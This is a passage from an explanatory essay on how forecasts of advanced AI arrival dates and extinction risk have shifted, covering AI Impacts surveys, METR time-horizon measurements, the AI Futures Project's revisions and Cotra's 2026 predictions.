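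It is also unclear whether an earlier median would have led to better grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got over the same length of time. Open Philanthropy justified the larger grant by arguing that TAI might come soon, and OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT. If Karnofsky had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 50% instead of 10%, the same reasoning would have made the OpenAI grant look even more attractive.

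## Surveys of AI researchers from 2009 to 2024

Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their forecasts, but they may not be typical of AI researchers. Since 2009, several groups have asked dozens and later thousands of AI researchers by what year human-level AI will have a 50% chance of existing. In the longest series of surveys, the forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier within two and a half years.

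### The surveys side by side

Seth Baum and two colleagues ran the earliest survey in the table at AGI-09, the 2009 conference whose attendees were optimistic while the AAAI panel was doubtful. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) combines answers collected from four groups in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts has run four rounds of a survey with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the 2016 round, but they reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in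 AI* (2022).

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

| Survey | Who was invited | Answers | Level of AI | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum et al., 2009 | people at a conference on AGI | 21 | passes a Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
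| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | people at AI conferences, a Greek AI society, the 100 most-cited authors | 170 (31%) | does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 | about 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang et al., 2019 | authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | does over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |
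| AI Impacts, 2022 | authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | HLMI | 2042 | 18 |

The 2013 and 2016 surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so the gap between their forecasts in the table is not strong evidence that researchers became much more pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom also used the abbreviation HLMI, but they defined it as a machine that could match a typical person in most professions. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended a pair of conferences on AGI. That group's median was 2040, while the median among the most-cited authors who replied was 2050. Only the four AI Impacts rounds are similar enough to show a trend.

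### How far the date moved

If researchers learned nothing new, their date would stay the same and the wait would shrink by one year every year. In the AI Impacts series, the date moved as follows:

- From 2016 to 2022, it moved from 2061 to 2060, one year earlier in six years.
- From 2022 to 2023, it moved from 2060 to 2047, 13 years earlier in about fourteen months.
- From 2023 to 2024, it moved from 2047 to 2042, five years earlier in another fourteen months.

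Between 2016 and 2024, surveyed researchers' forecasts of the time until advanced AI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop were the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers predicting an earlier date. About two thirds of that 19-year change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason for the new date, because authors from the original two conferences made up 58% of the 2023 sample and gave very similar answers to the rest. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among people who had answered the same version of the question and found it far too large to be due to chance.

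Most comparisons between survey rounds use different samples of researchers, so they can't show how individuals changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 and found that the group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the shift wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign before 2020 that the same researchers were moving their forecasts earlier.

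Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Researchers expected 21 of them earlier in the second survey and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, they moved 15 of 18 tasks later but moved HLMI 14 years earlier, which is odd because the tasks are steps toward HLMI. Perhaps ChatGPT made a single general system seem more plausible without making any one task seem much closer, but the survey answers aren't enough to confirm this.

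### Why the 2016 date is sometimes 2056

Two sources report different dates for human-level AI from the same 2016 survey. Levermore (2023), who scored some of the survey's forecasts, gives 2056, while *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives 2061.

When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, researchers gave a median answer of 40 years from 2016, or 2056. For the other figure, AI Impacts used three points from each respondent, such as the years by which that person gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061. The average included people who had answered a differently worded question, and they tended to give later dates.

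The 2022 round also has two dates for HLMI, 2059 in Grace's first report and 2060 in the published paper. The difference is probably due to rounding, since both put HLMI about 37 years away.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of its questions about dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, a researcher gives the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, the researcher gives the probability that it will be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

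The two versions produced different forecasts, though they should agree. If half of a group think HLMI has at least a 50% chance within 40 years, the group's median probability for 40 years should be 50%. But in 2016, researchers asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. In 2023, researchers' forecasts put a 50% chance 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years version.

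The wording changed the answer by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That makes the date unreliable, but it affects the trend less, because AI Impacts combines the two versions in the same way every time. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

The effect doesn't appear in every forecast. Levermore looked at ten of the narrower 2016 forecasts and found that the fixed-years version gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

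A much larger gap appears when AI Impacts asks about jobs instead of tasks. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
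| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. People who answered the question about full automation had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job probably led them to give a later date for all jobs.

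Most people who quote the surveys use only the HLMI date. Grace described her 2022 figure as "biasedly" leaving out the answers on full automation. Neither date is obviously right, and 2042 for HLMI is not the profession's settled opinion, since the same survey gives 2098 for full automation. Both dates moved earlier after 2022, by 18 years for HLMI and 66 years for full automation, which is good evidence that opinion really changed. Between 2016 and 2022 the two dates had moved in different directions, with full automation moving 28 years later.

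In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered during their careers. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years in the 2023 survey, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far below the 93 years forecast for full automation. This extrapolation assumes steady progress, but 60% of the researchers said their area had moved faster in the second half of their careers.

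### The 2016 milestones, scored

The dates for many of the 2016 survey's near-term forecasts have passed, though it is too early to check the long-range ones. Levermore checked 32 of the near-term forecasts in February 2023. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of trying, so he looked at which tasks the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey and allowed another year for laboratories to do them.

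By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen by then, and ten had. Some milestones were hard to judge, so his 90% range for the number that had happened was 7 to 15. For example, a few months after ChatGPT came out, he decided that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks.

He then calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

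| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every milestone 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |

The score gets worse in both directions, so the researchers were neither clearly too optimistic nor clearly too pessimistic about the general pace. Most forecasters in the benchmark contests did worse, although the survey milestones covered games and robots as well as language.

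The researchers were worse at predicting which milestones AI would reach. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as their forecasts. Their score was poor partly because Levermore rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. Six of the 24 milestones he counted at 10% happened, as did three of the seven at 50%. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers did know something about which tasks were more likely, but he tried only one shuffle.

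AI progressed faster than researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They had thought AI would take ten years to write good Python code and four to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*, but by early 2023 it had done only the first.

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were probably far too late. Their median forecast for AI winning the Putnam, an American contest for university students, was 2051, 35 years after the survey. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the comparable International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2023 researchers still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, though that order already looks doubtful.

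Levermore's scoring is now more than three years old. The median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed by the middle of 2026, so a new count would be a much better test. As Levermore warned, it still would not show whether people who accurately forecast milestones such as Python coding also accurately forecast HLMI.

### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts has asked every respondent about the long-run effects of HLMI, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five outcomes. Since 2022, it has also asked respondents for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

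| Estimate | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome from HLMI, median | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| The same, mean | – | 14% | 9% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | – | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| The same, mean | – | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but this overstates how much opinion changed. Many answers are exactly 5% or 10% because people like round numbers. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered at least 10%, so an increase of about three percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

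Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome from it fell from 14% to 9%. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

Researchers' answers also varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the 2023 answers with those of 241 language models. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% for researchers and from 3.5% to 15.8% for models. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, including these surveys, so their agreement isn't independent support for 10%.

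The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction from AI in general, even though the general question covers every case of the narrower one. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment by the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the organisers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but when they give a small figure such as 5%, they may often mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

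Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. According to Portfolio, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry in a survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers answer in their own words. This is compatible with the extinction estimates, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos. In the 2024 round, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at most 46% said the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

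Support for safety work has grown more than estimates of risk have. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Of that 23-point increase, 19 points came between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed. Researchers were divided on slowing AI progress. In 2024, 34% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said faster progress would.

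Opinion on an intelligence explosion also stayed steady across the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The 2009 AAAI panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

In the largest round, 85% of the people AI Impacts invited did not take part. If people who worry about AI were much more likely to respond, the risk estimates would be too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. More convincingly, the median estimate for extinction was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects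 of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure can't have come only from people already interested in the subject. Some bias could remain, because researchers who think the subject is silly may also have ignored the invitation.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier and gave extinction a higher probability. The companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on, so their staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round.

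For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI researchers in general, who may have chosen the field because they were optimistic about it.

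### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and scores the predictions as their dates pass, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel answered about 16 months after AI Impacts' fourth round, yet its experts' date is eight years later than that round's.

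Both panel dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 therefore falls to about 40% without that condition (half of 80%). The panel's unconditional 50% date would be roughly the year by which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), some time after 2050. The real gap between the panel and the AI Impacts survey is therefore larger than eight years.

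The definitions also differ. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panelists must agree that it exists. HLMI includes physical work, which should make it take longer, but it only has to be feasible rather than already built. The panel's question also concerns occupations, and asking about occupations led AI Impacts' respondents to give much later dates: 2098 for all occupations, compared with 2042 for all tasks. The panel's date of 2050 falls between the two.

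The panel's members also differ, and include economists and policy specialists, who may think more about obstacles outside the laboratory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert on the panel still predicted that AI would rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040. Portfolio notes, however, that the panel's experts expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

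Forecasts of AGI can be decades earlier when the definition is easier to meet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. These percentages are weak evidence because the sample was small and included anyone who had contributed to a paper or preprint on AI.

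## Did the revisions follow the evidence?

Cotra, Hinton, the surveyed researchers and the Metaculus crowd all moved their dates earlier after 2020, some more than once. When forecasters keep revising in the same direction, one suspects that they could have foreseen the change and made it sooner. Probability theory has a rule for checking this, but people often misstate it.

### What a consistent forecaster can predict

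A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. Many people take this to mean that you should never be able to predict which way you will revise. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith shows that this is wrong. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability now should be:

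0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person will probably become more worried, since their estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. But the average change still has to be zero (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32).

Carlsmith argues that people estimate AI risk by gut feeling, and that they don't feel much about a system that is still abstract. They might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% today and 50% when they meet the system, even though they had expected it all along. He had done this himself. He once put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems existed, so he was predicting that he would see machines better than people at science and strategy and be 92% sure that things would be fine. He soon realised that he expected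 to be much more frightened than that.

The rule also limits how likely forecasters can think a large increase in their own probability is. They should give at most a 1-in-x chance to their probability rising x-fold, because otherwise the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed their current one. Cotra's chance of transformative AI by 2036 went from 15% to 35%. A consistent forecaster at 15% could have given up to a 43% chance to reaching 35%, so that revision alone isn't evidence of a mistake. Someone who went from 0.1% to 10% should have been at least 99% sure that their probability would never rise that far. Carlsmith would still prefer that they say "oops" rather than keep the old number.

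People who think AGI is likely but probably safe should expect to get more worried as it gets closer, but only a little. An example credited to Katja Grace describes a similar situation. You are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If you pass the spot where a sign would have said "No waterfall" and there is no sign, you know the waterfall exists, and your risk rises to 10%. A jump to 50% would need some further surprise.

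One objection is that a person's later, frightened self may be less reliable than their present one. Someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their current estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call and mostly trusts his future self, who will have more data. That seems right for someone who has just watched a system do difficult work, but less so for someone who has just read an alarming essay.

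### What passing time does to a date

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "AGI by 2050", but not to a median date, which can drift predictably even if people learn only that AGI hasn't arrived.

A forecaster who always says AGI is 30 years away can be consistent. Suppose AGI has a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within 30 years is 0.977^30, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is 30 years ahead. That date is 2050 for a forecast made in 2020 and, if AGI still hasn't arrived, 2060 for one made in 2030. The forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by 2050 does fall, from 50% in 2020 to 37% in 2030.

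A forecast that keeps the same date as years pass without advanced AI has usually become more aggressive. The size of the change depends on how much probability the forecaster originally gave to those years. If it was almost none, there is nothing to adjust. The curve Legg described in 2011 had a median of about 2027. Half of its probability falls before late 2026, and removing that half moves the median to about 2031. His unchanged date of 2028 is therefore earlier than his old curve would now give. The survey median that stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022 probably reflects a small shift of the same kind.

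### METR's time horizon

The newest forecasts rely heavily on METR's measurements of the 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, which METR measures or estimates. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the horizon doubled every seven months up to mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. At those rates, it grows about 3.3-fold and 8-fold a year, respectively.

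By 2026 METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra explains that the range is so wide because METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and it had often guessed the human time instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time.

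Cotra, who now works at METR, also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks. Several people can usefully split a month of programming, but not an hour of debugging. If a year-long project consists mostly of shorter tasks, a model that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage the whole project, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching increase in ability. She thinks this would work only partly, because splitting up a project well is itself a long task.

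Wiblin adds some reasons not to read the horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do:

- The tasks are fairly tidy programming problems, which companies have trained their models on hardest, and writing code is only part of AI research.
- The people METR timed were new to the code. Someone who worked with it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time.
- At a model's 50% horizon, METR's rule of thumb is that the model always solves a third of the tasks, sometimes solves a third and never solves the rest. More attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves.

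Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports, using figures from inside the companies, that models doing real work succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 to 41 times higher.

If the gap stays constant, it matters less than it seems, because a factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. If he is right, the gap is widening, and forecasts built on the METR trend are too early by an increasing amount. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff may well hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some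 of the progress.

### A series that moved both ways

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, the forecaster from the 2021 benchmark contest. Over several years, both have published forecast dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

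The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the group's median forecasts up to January 2026. The April 2026 figures below come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
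| November 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2035 | 10 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | January 2035 | 9 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | 3 | about mid-2033 | 7 |

The authors had given 2027 as their most likely year, not their median. Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from 2027, and several articles compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median did move about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. By April 2026 it was only one year later than in April 2025, which again put AGI three years away. A forecaster who gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year would also have moved their median one year later over those twelve months.

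Kokotajlo wrote that his dates were later because events were running somewhat slower than the scenario, and Lifland explained his by saying he had corrected errors in their model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. With data up to July, they raised this to about 75%, which suggests that the forecast was too fast, but not wildly so.

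Wiblin, by contrast, thinks opinion followed mood in late 2025. Many people were moving their dates for advanced AI later, even though Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was rising as fast as it ever had and GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was on trend. His criticism is fair for people who had expected steady progress and moved their dates later when they got it. It is less fair for Kokotajlo, who had predicted faster progress and didn't see it.

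The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April 2026 revision to both measurements and impressions. New METR results led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks a fully automated coder needs, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each. On a simple doubling trend, this judgement, which nobody else can check, accounts for roughly a third of his 18-month shift.

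In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The team assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and expected full automation of coding at an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to about May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the team derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same growth would take 15 months. Methods based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and they admitted that they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their views.

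Less than three months later the forecast changed again. In its 5 November report on the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the team's most aggressive, had given that rate less than a 4% chance. He had also given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team, would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI, as they define it, arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

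Under the consistency rule, forecasters should revise a lot after a result they gave less than a 4% chance. The August forecast, however, seems to have been too narrow. The size of the surprise also depends on where in METR's range the true value lies. At the low end, progress is 1.3 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.24. This would hardly be a surprise, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as the newsletter writer Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

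The November dates aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones either. Until August, only some of the authors allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Since then, they have all forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and leaving out delays can only make a forecast earlier.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Over the 13 months from that model's release to the end of 2026, five hours would grow to about 18 at the longer-run rate of a doubling every seven months, or to about 48 at the recent rate of one every four. She stayed close to the slower trend but raised her guess a little in case the faster one was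 real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she then guessed that the true figure in December would be over 100 hours.

She had also named ten concrete tasks, in pairs. In each pair she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her scores as of 13 August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
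|---|---|---|
| Playing games | done: finished a *Pokémon* game | not done |
| Logistics | unclear: a child's birthday party | far off: a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | close: a coherent four-minute film | not done |
| Designing games | probably done: a simple story game | not done |
| Mathematics | done: the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | ambiguous: a paper for a top journal |

If her probabilities were right, AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had done three, counting the probable one, and two more were doubtful. Her forecast was therefore somewhat too slow, and she estimates the milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. But ten tasks is a small sample, and she chose ones that are easy to specify, which tends to favour AI. Two AI models also helped her score the tasks, and they disagreed about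 the birthday party.

When she made these predictions, several people whose views she respects told her she was probably expecting too much. She had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which others in the field thought was a bit high, including some who generally expect advanced AI sooner than she does. Lower numbers would have made her forecasts less accurate for the time horizon and for the three tasks AI had done by August, but more accurate for any task it fails to do by December.

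### Causes other than evidence

People also revise their forecasts, or decline to, because of what others will think. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she said that a bigger change would have made people think less of her earlier judgement, which gave her a motive to move slowly and hope that the old forecast would turn out right. If the evidence justifies going from 15% to 35%, and a forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each year, their forecasts will be 25%, then 30%, then 32.5%, and anyone watching could predict the next one.

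She also saw pressures in the other direction. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and that belief helped justify their choice of career. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would have said they were too early. She noticed that she wasn't as curious about their objections as she should have been, and that she spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI advances quickly. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out her reluctance to revise, because reluctance slows a revision down while the views of the people around her affect where it ends.

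Lifland's record has signs of both. From 2021 to April 2025 his median moved from 2060 to 2031 in five steps, all toward earlier dates. If earlier and later moves had been equally likely, five earlier moves in a row would happen about one time in 32, and passing time should have pushed the date later. His later revisions in 2025 reversed only about four of the 29 years. He started with a late date partly because he discounted the views of AI safety people, who he thought were selected for expecting AI soon. He had good reasons for some of the steps. In July 2022, for example, he moved his median ten years earlier because he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. But he attributes a later move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people with earlier dates.

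Deferring to well-informed friends can be sensible, but it makes agreement weaker evidence. If 20 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.5 + 0.5/20, or 52.5% of one person's. Their average is therefore no more reliable than that of two independent forecasters. The people whose dates moved in November 2026 are a small group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Cotra and Paul Christiano, two of the most prominent, are married. Most of the group were also reacting to the same report, and Anthropic had redacted its best evidence.

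Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the speed-up, which is why thezvi complained in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that forecasters should have moved months earlier. If forecasters thought METR would probably confirm those claims, most of the revision should already have been in their numbers. That is a fair use of the consistency rule, but companies have reasons to exaggerate, so independent confirmation is real news, and the AI Futures team had written down how unlikely it thought the result was. (He also thinks that some people are now overreacting, and puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.)

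### Were forecasters predictably too slow?

There is strong evidence that forecasts for tests of language and mathematics were predictably too low. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores two years in a row, and the 2022 superforecasters' estimates were still too low after they raised them. By then, someone could have made better forecasts by adjusting the crowd's upwards. But nearly all these errors came from underestimating how much language models would improve, so they are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones.

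The same adjustment, moving dates earlier on the theory that forecasters are always too slow, would have failed elsewhere. It would have made the driverless-car companies' dates and Hinton's forecast about radiologists even less accurate. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later for most of the year that began in August 2025. At the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2027, and subtracting a few years would have meant expecting AGI by about 2024.

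Forecasters now expect AGI sooner, but until it arrives or the predicted dates pass, nobody knows whether the old forecasts were too late or the new ones are too early. In 2026, Wiblin moved his own expectations about a year earlier, but he still takes the mid-2030s seriously. He argues that if experiments are limited by computing power, a company could replace all its researchers with AI and only double its speed of progress. The AI Futures team's newest forecast will be among the first that anyone can check, by seeing whether a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027.
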